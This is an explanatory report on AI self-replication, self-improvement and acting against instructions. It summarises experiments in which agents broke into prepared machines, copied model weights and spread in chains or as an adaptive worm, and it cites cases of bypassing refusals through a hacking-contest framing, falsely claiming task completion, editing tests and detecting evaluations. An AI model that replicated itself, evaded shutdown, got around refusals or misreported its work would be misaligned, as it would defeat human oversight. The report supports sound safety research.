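# How close AI systems are to copying and improving themselves, and how expert estimates compare

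## What would an AI system need in order to copy itself, improve itself or act against its instructions?

Discussions of how people might lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) often focus on three capabilities. An AI system might copy itself to new computers and keep running there, which researchers call self-replication. It might improve itself or build its own successors. If those successors then build better ones without people directing the work, the process is called recursive self-improvement. An AI system might also act against its instructions, by doing what its developer or user has forbidden or by pursuing a goal they did not set. Each capability involves several technical steps, and an AI system can manage some of them but fail at others, so there is no single answer to how close AI systems are.

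In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's argument for self-improvement does not require the machine to copy itself. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted by Scribner (2026) in *What "RSI" means*.

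A program does not need intelligence to copy itself. In the early 1970s a program named Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version also left copies behind, and a second program, Reaper, searched for the copies and logged them out. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto that looked for an idle machine on the local network, loaded themselves into it and then looked for the next. One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed, probably because one copy had become corrupted. They stopped the worm with an emergency signal they had built in beforehand, which left 100 dead machines around the building. Another worm ran for over a month. These worms spread only because Xerox's idle machines accepted requests to restart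 over the network. An AI system might get into machines that nobody had prepared for it, but it would also have to copy far more data.

### What a copy consists of

The model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, a process called inference. A model run once gives one answer and stops. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word "agent" for a model inside a loop: it receives information, chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result, and continues until it reaches a stopping condition. The software that makes this possible is called the harness, and it includes the standing instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that runs the loop.

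An experiment at the research organization Palisade Research shows what has to move. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed agents to set up a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on another machine. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights and run them. The copy needed four things:

- the weights, about 119 gigabytes;
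- an inference server, the program that loads the weights into the graphics processors and answers requests;
- the harness, in this case a publicly available program that lets the model work from a command line;
- the prompt, the written instruction that tells the agent what to do.

It also needed a machine with two H100 processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The weights are only a file on a disk until the inference server runs them, and without a harness the running model can only answer questions.

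Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, by contrast, have weights that stay on servers the company controls. An agent built on one of them sends text to those servers and receives text back, so the agent's own computer holds only the harness. To copy itself in full, the agent would first have to steal its own weights. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, the agents installed Qwen's weights rather than their own, which is evidence that they can do the installation work but not that they can copy themselves.

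In a looser sense of copying, the agent duplicates only its harness and memory and keeps buying inference from a provider, which can close the account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its account of agents that cover their own costs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the agent to replicate its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. The strict sense matters more for loss of control, because a copy that holds its own weights does not depend on any company's servers.

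### The steps of copying

Self-replication in the strict sense takes five steps.

1. **Get computing power.** The agent must rent a machine, which takes money and usually an account, or break into one. Most machines will not do, since few have graphics processors with enough memory.
2. **Get the weights.** For an open-weight model this can be as simple as a download from a public website. For a closed model it means getting a very large file past the developer's security.
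3. **Install and start them.** The agent checks disk space and hardware, installs the inference server, loads the weights, adds the harness and tests whether the copy responds.
4. **Stay running.** The copy must keep its machine, whether by paying the bill or by escaping the owner's notice.
5. **Repeat.** The copy must carry out the earlier steps itself. If it cannot, the spread ends with it.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, groups much the same work under four headings: obtaining resources, extracting weights, deploying them and persisting.

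Staying running is the step that short experiments capture least well. Qu and colleagues give two conditions for it. First, an agent that rents its machines must earn at least what it spends, or E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of inference, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts over the same period. An agent on stolen machines pays no rent but still risks discovery. Second, new copies must start faster than people take old ones down, though no individual copy has to survive for long. A family that starts ten copies a week grows if defenders remove eight a week and dies out if they keep removing twelve.

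### The steps of improving

"Self-improvement" covers more varied activities. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, complain that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions, from a model correcting its own draft to a system doing AI research. Four steps lead from modest changes to the process Good had in mind.

1. **Change the harness.** The agent rewrites its own instructions, tools or memory while the weights stay as they are. People can read and undo such changes.
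2. **Change the weights.** The system trains its own model further, for instance on examples it has generated itself. *SIA* (2026) describes work on harnesses and work on weights as two largely separate fields, and tries to join them.
3. **Train a successor.** AI systems do the research, write the code, prepare the data and run the training for a new model.
4. **Repeat with gains.** The successor does the same work better than its predecessor did.

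An AI system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Suppose an agent writes itself a better tool for searching files and then solves more programming problems. It may still be no better at designing agents, in which case the next round starts with the same skill at improvement as the last. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that makes this distinction. The lowest level is self-modification, as in computer viruses that alter their own code without getting better at anything. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns. Only strong recursive self-improvement improves the ability to improve. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a practical test for the strong kind, taken from Duan and colleagues.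 Each system must produce better successors than the one before it did, with comparable budgets and an independent party judging the results. Whether the gains would grow or shrink from round to round is a separate, mathematical question.

All four steps also depend on what Chen and colleagues call the evaluator, which determines what counts as "better". It may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. If the evaluator is wrong, the loop will select the wrong changes. In nearly all the work Chen and colleagues surveyed, people still audit the outcomes, even where the scoring is automatic.

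*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can run through a whole research organization of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. It does not require a single program to edit its own code. The process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

### The steps of acting against instructions

An AI system can act against its instructions without much technical ability. It needs a goal that conflicts with what people told it to do, and it has to act on that goal and keep doing so.

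Training can accidentally give a system a goal that conflicts with its instructions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In reward hacking, the system scores well by cheating the measure. For example, a model rewarded when software tests pass may learn to edit the tests. In goal misgeneralization, the measure is sound, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score during training and makes it behave wrongly later. Whether a system is acting against its instructions also depends on whose instructions count. A model that refuses a user's request because its developer trained it to refuse is disobeying the user but following the developer.

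A model might act against its instructions once, for example by editing a test, and stop when someone corrects it. To keep going, it would have to hide what it was doing, resist correction or avoid being shut down. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme that separates this persistence from the damage done. Its mildest category, "deviation", covers minor harm that people can easily interrupt. "Bounded" loss of control is severe but still easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and hard to interrupt.

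### Why one capability does not bring the others

The Palisade agents copied Qwen because a prompt told them to, without needing any wish to spread. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May. Claude therefore helps build its successors, but it does so without copying itself, and people still choose the goals. A model that cheats on a programming exercise acts against its instructions without copying or improving itself.

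Copying, self-improvement and acting against instructions are more worrying in combination than separately. A disobedient system on a single machine is easy to switch off, but switching off the original achieves little if it has working copies on machines its developer does not control.

Researchers therefore separate capability (whether a system can do something if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries unprompted). A single success rate can easily mix the two. In the first stage of the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, often on the grounds that it amounted to unauthorized access. It produced a working copy in 9 of the other 47. Air and colleagues report this as 19%, which is the right figure for capability. Counting the refusals would give 7%, which would reflect the model's willingness as much as its skill. The refusals were weak protection,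 since presenting the task as a hacking contest could get around them.

A capability can be dangerous even if a system has little propensity to use it, because a person can deliberately release a self-copying agent. Propensity is also harder to measure than capability, because a researcher has to leave the system free to misbehave without asking it to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Good behavior in a test may therefore reveal little about behavior elsewhere.

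### Single steps, whole sequences and four levels of maturity

Some capability tests examine each step separately, often with the earlier steps already done for the system. End-to-end tests require the system to complete every step in one run, which is much harder because failures accumulate. If a system has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of eight steps, it will complete all eight only 43% of the time. In the 47 Palisade runs that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did not refuse, it gained full control of the target machine in 30 and ended with a working copy in 9.

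End-to-end tests can still be easy. Air and colleagues gave their agents the address of a target machine with one simple security flaw, no active defenses and enough graphics memory for the model. They did not test whether the agents could find such a machine on the open internet.

A four-level scale reflects these differences. It ranks what people have observed, so a system's true ability may be higher than its level.

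| Level of maturity | Self-replication | Self-improvement | Acting against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps shown | An agent rents a server in one test and installs a model in another | An agent improves its harness in one test and speeds up training code in another | A model breaks a rule in one test and conceals information in another |
| Whole sequence shown in an easy test | An agent breaks into a prepared machine and starts a copy, which does the same to the next machine | AI agents train a small model that proves better than they were at training the next one | In a staged scenario, a model adopts a goal nobody set, acts on it and continues after a correction |
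| Whole sequence under ordinary real conditions | An agent finds suitable machines itself and gets past normal security | AI agents develop a leading company's next model without direction, and that model does the following round better | The same conduct appears in everyday use |
| Sustained without people and despite attempts to stop it | Copies survive for months while owners and cloud companies remove them | Improvement continues over several generations although people try to halt it | The system pursues its goal for weeks while people try to shut it down |

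Qu and colleagues rank agents by how independent they are. On their scale, an agent first depends on a human sponsor, then pays its own costs, then persists through copies and finally adapts its own code. Unlike the maturity scale, theirs does not rank how demanding the conditions were, so an agent that copies itself across a laboratory network could rank high even if the test was easy.

The upper two levels may remain hard to test even with better test design. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They add that responsible research may never be able to provide such evidence for the most dangerous properties. No careful laboratory would release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see whether anyone could stop it, so evidence for the top level would probably have to come from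 an incident.

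## Which separate steps of copying itself can an AI system do?

By the end of 2025, AI systems could do many of the separate steps of copying themselves, at least in simplified tests. The best could rent a computer, then install and run a model on it. They had more trouble passing identity checks, taking weights from a well-defended server and keeping copies running. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that has tested leading models since November 2023.

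### What RepliBench tested

In *RepliBench* (April 2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI broke self-replication into parts with a version of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. They started from the outcome, an AI system that copies itself across the internet, and worked out what it would require. They then divided each requirement further until they reached something they could test. The result was 20 families of tasks, containing 86 individual tasks, in four domains:

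- **Obtaining resources.** One task is to sign up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message verification.
- **Obtaining weights.** The agent must copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength, such as encryption.
- **Replicating onto computers.** The agent sets up copies of itself across a network of machines, and the test checks whether a copy can then do the same.
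- **Persistence.** In one task the agent builds a system for controlling a network of machines remotely, following a fixed specification.

All of this took place in a closed-off environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

Black and colleagues tested five models and scored them by pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants.

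A pass@10 of 50% is a low threshold. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10. This reaches 50% when p is about 6.7%, or one success in 15 attempts. Whether allowing ten attempts is realistic depends on the step. An agent that fails to open a cloud account can usually try again, but one that sets off an alarm while stealing weights may not be able to. If an agent needs to complete four steps and has a 6.7% chance at each attempt, it would complete all four about 6% of the time with ten attempts per step. With one attempt per step, it would do so about twice in 100,000 runs.

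The models did best at tasks with a clear interface, according to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement. They navigated cloud providers' websites, started machines of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency transactions. They could also write programs that spread themselves. They could copy model weights out past simple security but struggled with more realistic defenses and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

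Some models persuaded simulated people to give them money, but every model failed a "know your customer" identity check of the kind banks use. To pass, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card that would fool a simple checking system. Models often tried to draw the card from scratch with image-editing code, which gave crude results. Others used an image generator or combined the two methods. AISI concluded that a model without human accomplices would have great difficulty using ordinary financial services. It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because better image generators had come out since the test.

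### What a pass or a failure proves

AISI designed RepliBench to support the argument that a model probably cannot copy itself if it cannot do one of the steps that copying requires. A developer could use that argument as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate. A model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence, because failures accumulate across the steps.

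Failing at a step shows that an AI system can't copy itself only if that step is necessary. An agent that breaks into computers instead of renting them may never face an identity check, and one that copies an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights. Failing either task therefore rules out only some routes to replication. AISI allows for this by limiting its conclusion to the account of replication on which it based the tests.

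A failed run does not always show that the model was unable to do the task. In some runs, models claimed to have finished a task without having done anything. In others, they noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions not to. The scores therefore reflect both what the models can do and what they tend to do, and may understate what they could do for someone who got around their reluctance.

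### Newer measurements

The April 2025 scores are now largely out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in December 2025. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These figures are average success rates over ten attempts at each task, a much stricter measure than pass@10. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would score 10% on this measure and about 65% on pass@10, so the 2025 figures from the two publications are not directly comparable.

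In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in sequence while staying undetected. It also warned that its tests may underestimate what models can do, because AISI often cannot train a model further for the task, does not give the model as much computing power as it could use, and does not always build a special harness.

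AISI lists no later replication scores among its blog posts through October 2026, but it has published results on related skills. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed-off environments researchers run them in. By the end of April, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Another of its 2026 studies found that agents solve harder tasks when allowed more computing power. Current models would therefore probably do better on RepliBench than 2025 models, especially at taking weights from behind realistic defenses. The size of the improvement is unknown, and hacking skill gives little indication of whether an agent could earn money or keep a copy running for months.

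### Copying with access already granted

RepliBench tested many steps separately. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested fewer steps, but in one continuous run. They built agents from 32 models, nearly all open-weight, and told each agent to replicate itself as a new running instance on a second machine.

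The agent had to log in, transfer its weights and harness, install the necessary software, and start the model and the agent program. It had two hours with a larger model and 40 minutes with a smaller one. A run counted as successful if both programs were running on the second machine and the new agent responded to a greeting from the tester. Each system had ten attempts.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The two best, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven runs out of ten. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. One of these, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, succeeded three times. Success also correlated with general ability, and no system succeeded if its model averaged below about 39 on LiveBench, a general test of language models.

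One objection is that copying files to a machine is easy once you have access to it, and the prompt gave the agent the address of the login service and the passkey. The agent's own folder contained scripts for starting the model and the agent. The "second machine" was a container, a walled-off environment that behaves like a separate computer, on the same physical server as the original. The agent therefore did not have to break into a computer, and neither did the Xerox worms, which spread to machines that accepted them. The agent also did not have to find a computer, pay for one or move its weights across the internet.

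The task did require some problem-solving. Pan and colleagues gave the agents no installation guide and deliberately left necessary packages off the list of software to install. In one successful run, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct began with a vague plan to get an access token, start the container and replicate inside it. As it explored its own files, it worked out which script would start the model and added the missing stages to its plan. The run took 32 steps. Pan and colleagues report other successful runs on machines with missing tools, restricted network access or too little disk space. Unlike a conventional worm, which follows a procedure its author wrote in advance, these agents worked out much of their procedure as they went along.

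Pan and colleagues also argued that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had underestimated their own models. Both companies had reported that their models could do only a few of the key tasks involved in replication, yet Pan's team succeeded with models that ranked lower on public leaderboards. The harness may partly explain this, since it prompted the model at each step to state what was missing, what it had learned and what its next three steps would be. But the tasks also differed. OpenAI's tests involved a bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's involved Google's cloud service, and Pan and colleagues treat both as equivalent to logging in with a passkey given in the prompt. The Fudan task was harder in another respect, because agents had to copy their own weights and harness, while the companies' tests used a small public model. The comparison therefore does not establish that the companies underestimated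 their models.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed both lines of work and rated the overall evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because Pan's results support the capability and RepliBench's are evidence against it. The results conflict less than this suggests, because a model can be good at installing itself on a machine it has been given and still be unable to get or keep one. The results on installation probably differ because RepliBench's hardest copying task required the copy to replicate in turn, whereas Pan's required only that the copy answer a greeting.

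Air and colleagues class Pan's experiment, along with a 2025 study of unprompted replication by Zhang and colleagues, as work in which the agent already had access to its target. On the maturity scale, Pan's result falls between doing separate steps and completing the whole sequence in an easy test. The experiment joined the middle steps together but did not include getting a machine at the start or having the copy repeat the process at the end.

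### Levels of copying and persistence

Copying to a new place and surviving there are different skills, and *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) rates them on separate scales from 0 to 5. The replication scale begins with copying a file within a folder. Level 2 is copying to a neighboring container, level 3 is copying to a remote machine, and higher levels involve spreading through a network. The persistence scale begins with a program that stops when its parent program stops. At level 1 the program continues as a hidden background process, at level 2 it schedules its own restart, and at level 5 it survives in the hardware or in the software that runs virtual machines.

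Eight models attempted five tasks each and passed 26 of the 40 attempts. The highest level any model reached was 2 on both scales, but the tasks tested no higher level, so the result does not show the limit of the models' abilities. The tasks also required very little of the agents, which copied program code rather than model weights and in some tasks could run a harmless command instead of making a copy. Each container had about one gigabyte of disk space, less than a hundredth of what the Qwen copy in the Palisade experiment needed.

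Raizada and colleagues also combine success, speed, stealth and use of computing resources into a single score, which is a poor guide to ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first after passing only two. The two scales are more useful because they show how an agent could copy itself widely and still disappear when someone restarts the machines.

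### The best result for each step

The tests' largest omissions concern what an agent would need to keep running on its own. Raizada and colleagues left out buying computing power because it was too complex to simulate, and Pan and colleagues supplied the computing power themselves. Nobody tried to find and remove the copies in either experiment. The table gives the best results for each step, in words where AISI published no figure for that step.

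| Step | Best result | Date | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a computer | Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and starting suitable machines (AISI) | April 2025; still among the strongest areas in late 2025 | Real providers' fraud checks, where the service was simulated |
| Earn money | Some models persuaded simulated people to give them money (AISI) | April 2025 | Real customers, and steady income that covers the agent's costs |
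| Pass an identity check | No model succeeded (AISI) | April 2025 | Newer image generators, and checks stricter than the simple one in the test |
| Get the weights | Models copied weights past simple security (Black and colleagues) | April 2025 | The full defenses of a leading AI company |
| Install and start a copy | Two models succeeded in 70% of runs with access granted (Pan and colleagues); Claude Opus 4.6 later installed Qwen in 81% of runs it did not refuse, after breaking in first (Air and colleagues) | March 2025; May 2026 | Finding a suitable machine on the open internet |
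| Stay running | Three of eight models passed every task, including scheduling a restart (Raizada and colleagues) | September 2025 | Rent, weights, and anyone trying to remove the copy |
| Have the copy repeat the process | Models struggled with the group of tasks that includes this one (AISI); a chain of copies later succeeded on prepared machines (Air and colleagues) | Late 2025; May 2026 | Targets that nobody had prepared, and defenders who respond |

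## Can an AI system carry out the whole sequence and spread from machine to machine?

Since May 2026, two experiments published within a month of each other have shown that an AI system can carry out the whole sequence and spread between machines that researchers had made easy to enter. Palisade Research measured how often an agent could break into a machine and install a working model there, and then had the copies attack further machines. A team from the University of Toronto and three other institutions released an AI-driven worm into a simulated company network for a week at a time. Palisade's experiment is better evidence that a model can copy its own weights to another machine, while the Toronto experiment is more useful for understanding how an agent can spread through a varied network even though many of its attempts fail.

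### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade ran most of their tests in two containers on one server. The agent worked in the first container, which also held the files it was supposed to copy. The second ran a small web application with a security flaw. Such flaws turn up regularly in real software, but the tests used easy examples. The application also contained login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do.

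In each run, a single prompt told the agent to break in and set up a copy, and nobody helped it after that. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the application, obtaining the login details, logging in and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copy: finding the model's files, getting the weights onto the new machine, starting the inference server and receiving an answer from the new model. A run succeeded if the new model answered, whether or not it could then attack anything. The whole project included more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the prompt.

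The table gives the results for the first target. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the success rates they report, and the last column shows the rates with refusals included.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
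| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

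Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and hardly any of the gain came from better hacking. Claude Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time it tried. It transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the inference server in 26, but the new model answered in only 6. Very few of Opus 4.6's runs failed at each stage. Claude improved most at installing a model on a new machine, which was one of the weaker areas in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. By the time Air and colleagues published, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reduced the role of replication in their safety rules.

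The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Air and colleagues used these runs to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they are as capable as the best closed ones. The prompt did not suggest downloading Qwen's weights from the internet, but some agents, most often those built on Opus 4.6, worked out that the weights were public and did this instead of transferring them from the original machine.

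Comparisons between model families are less reliable than comparisons within one. The Claude and GPT agents did the whole job in a single session, using a harness that Palisade had written. The Qwen agents used publicly available harnesses and handed the copying over to a second agent, since one session could not hold all the information. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of them, so its 19% score partly reflects problems with the handover. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, on 48 and 36 runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for both fall between about 20% and almost 50%. Qwen3.6-27B's result is still notable because the model runs on one graphics processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

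### A chain across four countries

Air and colleagues tested whether a model can spread from machine to machine, which answering a test question does not show. They rented four machines from three cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The last three each ran a different web application with a different flaw. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt and did not intervene after that.

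The agent broke into the American machine, transferred its own weights and harness, started the copy, and passed on the original prompt. The copy then attacked the machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to the machine in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues ended the experiment there, with the last copy running and able to attack further targets.

This is self-replication in the strict sense, since every copy ran its own weights on its own hardware. The prompt contained no attack code and no information about the later targets, so each copy had to find the flaw itself. However, the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name led to the next target, which meant no copy had to look for one. They had also made sure that every target had a graphics processor large enough for the model.

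The four-country chain was a single demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate. To measure rates for later hops, Air and colleagues returned to containers and used the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had set up, then repeatedly started the copy from that state against a new target. Again excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

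### How often would a chain succeed?

With one attempt at each hop, the chance of completing the three-hop chain is the product of the measured rates, 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 1 in 1,000.

Counting refusals as failures makes a successful chain rarer still, at about one in 11,000. The model refused none of the 114 runs at the second hop but 327 of the 421 at the third, with the same weights. The higher figure, which leaves refusals out, is the better guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wanted the chain to succeed could look for a wording that the model accepts.

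Both figures understate the risk, because an agent can try more than once. Ten independent attempts would raise a 6% chance of success to 46%, by the same formula as for RepliBench's pass@10. Better models also raise the chance, as the table shows, but its second and third rows assume that a model succeeds at every hop as often as it does at the first, which nobody has measured.

| Success rate of a single attempt | Three hops, one attempt at each | Three hops, up to ten attempts at each |
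|---|---|---|
| 19%, then 9%, then 6% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 0.1% | 25% |
| 33% at every hop (Qwen3.6-27B at its first hop) | 3.6% | 95% |
| 81% at every hop (Claude Opus 4.6 at its first hop) | 53% | Over 99% |

The last row describes an open-weight model that is as good at this task as Opus 4.6 was in February 2026. Claude would not achieve that result, because it installs Qwen, and Qwen would have to make every hop from the second onward. If Claude makes the first hop and Qwen continues at its measured rates, the figure is about 0.4% with one attempt per hop.

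The assumption that attempts are independent is partly justified. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against the same vulnerable machine with the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini exploited every flaw in 56 runs and used 98 different strategies in its 100 attempts. An agent that fails once may therefore take another route the next time. But Erdem's runs were separate trials, whereas an agent attacking a real machine may have crashed the service or alerted the owner in an earlier attempt.

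One copy of an agent can also attack many machines, and the number of copies grows as long as each produces more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. This takes 17 attempts per copy at a 6% success rate and four at 33%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests. If failed attempts take no longer, a copy could make 17 attempts in less than a day, provided it can find 17 suitable machines.

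### The adaptive worm

The Toronto experiment, reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), used such retries. Its worm uses a language model to examine each machine and devise an attack for it. A conventional worm, such as the WannaCry worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, exploits a fixed list of security flaws, and owners can stop it by fixing those flaws. The team, from Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, does not name the language model, an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor.

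The simulated network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows servers and internet-connected devices such as cameras. Guan and colleagues planted at least one flaw in each. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting the worm on one machine and letting it run for seven days without help. They checked the machines directly rather than relying on the worm's logs, because the worm could alter its own code.

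On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The copying continued for 5.1 generations on average, and two of the 15 runs reached a seventh.

The worm exploited 70% of the network (23.1 of 33 machines), not the 73.8% that Guan and colleagues report or the "nearly three-quarters" in Fortune (2026). Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of vulnerabilities identified, gives 73.8%. The published figure for copies, 61.8%, is correct (20.4 of 33).

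The worm gained full control in 44% of attempts, and most failures came from mistakes in the attack code that the model wrote. Once it had control, it started a copy 88% of the time, so about 39% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, arrives at a similar 37% and adds in *Import AI 467* that a rate this low leaves room to use the worm as a test for future open-weight models. The worm still reached most of the network because other copies returned to machines where the first attempts had failed. Copies also shared the passwords they found and reserved targets so that two of them did not attack the same machine at once.

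The model did this with the help of an elaborate harness. Guan and colleagues divided the attack into eight phases, with separate instructions and tools for each, and supplied information about known flaws as the worm needed it. When the agent had to install copies unaided, it kept making errors, so they gave it ready-made tools for packaging and starting a copy. The 88% therefore measures the model and these tools together. The supplied information also let the worm use flaws newer than the model's training data. On three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

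The worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Defenders would have more time to respond than they do against a conventional worm, although Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten that time.

### Did the worm run on captured hardware?

Guan and colleagues describe the worm as running on stolen computing power, but the 15 main runs did not test this. The researchers had 30 graphics processors and wanted to run all 15 networks at once, so they served the model from a shared pool outside the simulated networks. A copy that needed the model sent its request back through its chain of predecessors to the first machine, which forwarded it to the pool. The worm captured machines that stood in for ones with graphics processors but did not run its model on them, so disconnecting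 the pool would have stopped every copy.

A separate test covered inference on captured hardware, using five virtual machines with real graphics processors. The agent started with full access and had to install the model, start the inference server and launch a copy that could use it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It managed to launch a copy that relied on a model running elsewhere in 30 of the 32.

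Each part of a self-sustaining worm therefore worked, but no single run combined them. This matters because an early failure, when the worm has captured only one or two suitable machines, could leave all its copies without a model. Palisade's four-country chain did combine breaking in with moving the model, but it made only three hops, along a prepared route.

Most of the worm's copies were also incomplete, strictly speaking, because they did not include the model. Of the 33 machines in the network's design, 28 had no graphics processor, so a copy on one of them was only the harness and relied on a model running elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, that model would run on other captured machines, so no company could stop the worm by closing an account.

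### Harder targets

The break-in step was easier in Palisade's test than in a larger study from Fudan University. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models against 300 servers, ten built around each of 30 publicly known flaws. Every server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three services with no known flaws, so the agent had to work out where to attack. It had the server's address, standard security tools and at most 40 minutes.

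The models broke into between 10.7% and 69.3% of the servers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, and Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind, at 68% with one secure service and 66% with three. Adding secure services made little difference to most models. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4.5 had taken full control in every run it did not refuse, which suggests that target was easy. More capable models generally succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.89 between LiveBench scores and success on the simpler servers.

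Luo and colleagues gave each model three tries at each server and counted it as a success if any try worked, so their published rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's, which count every run. If the tries were independent, the best model's average success rate on a single try was between 33%, if all servers were equally hard, and 69%, if the model always succeeded on some servers and never on others.

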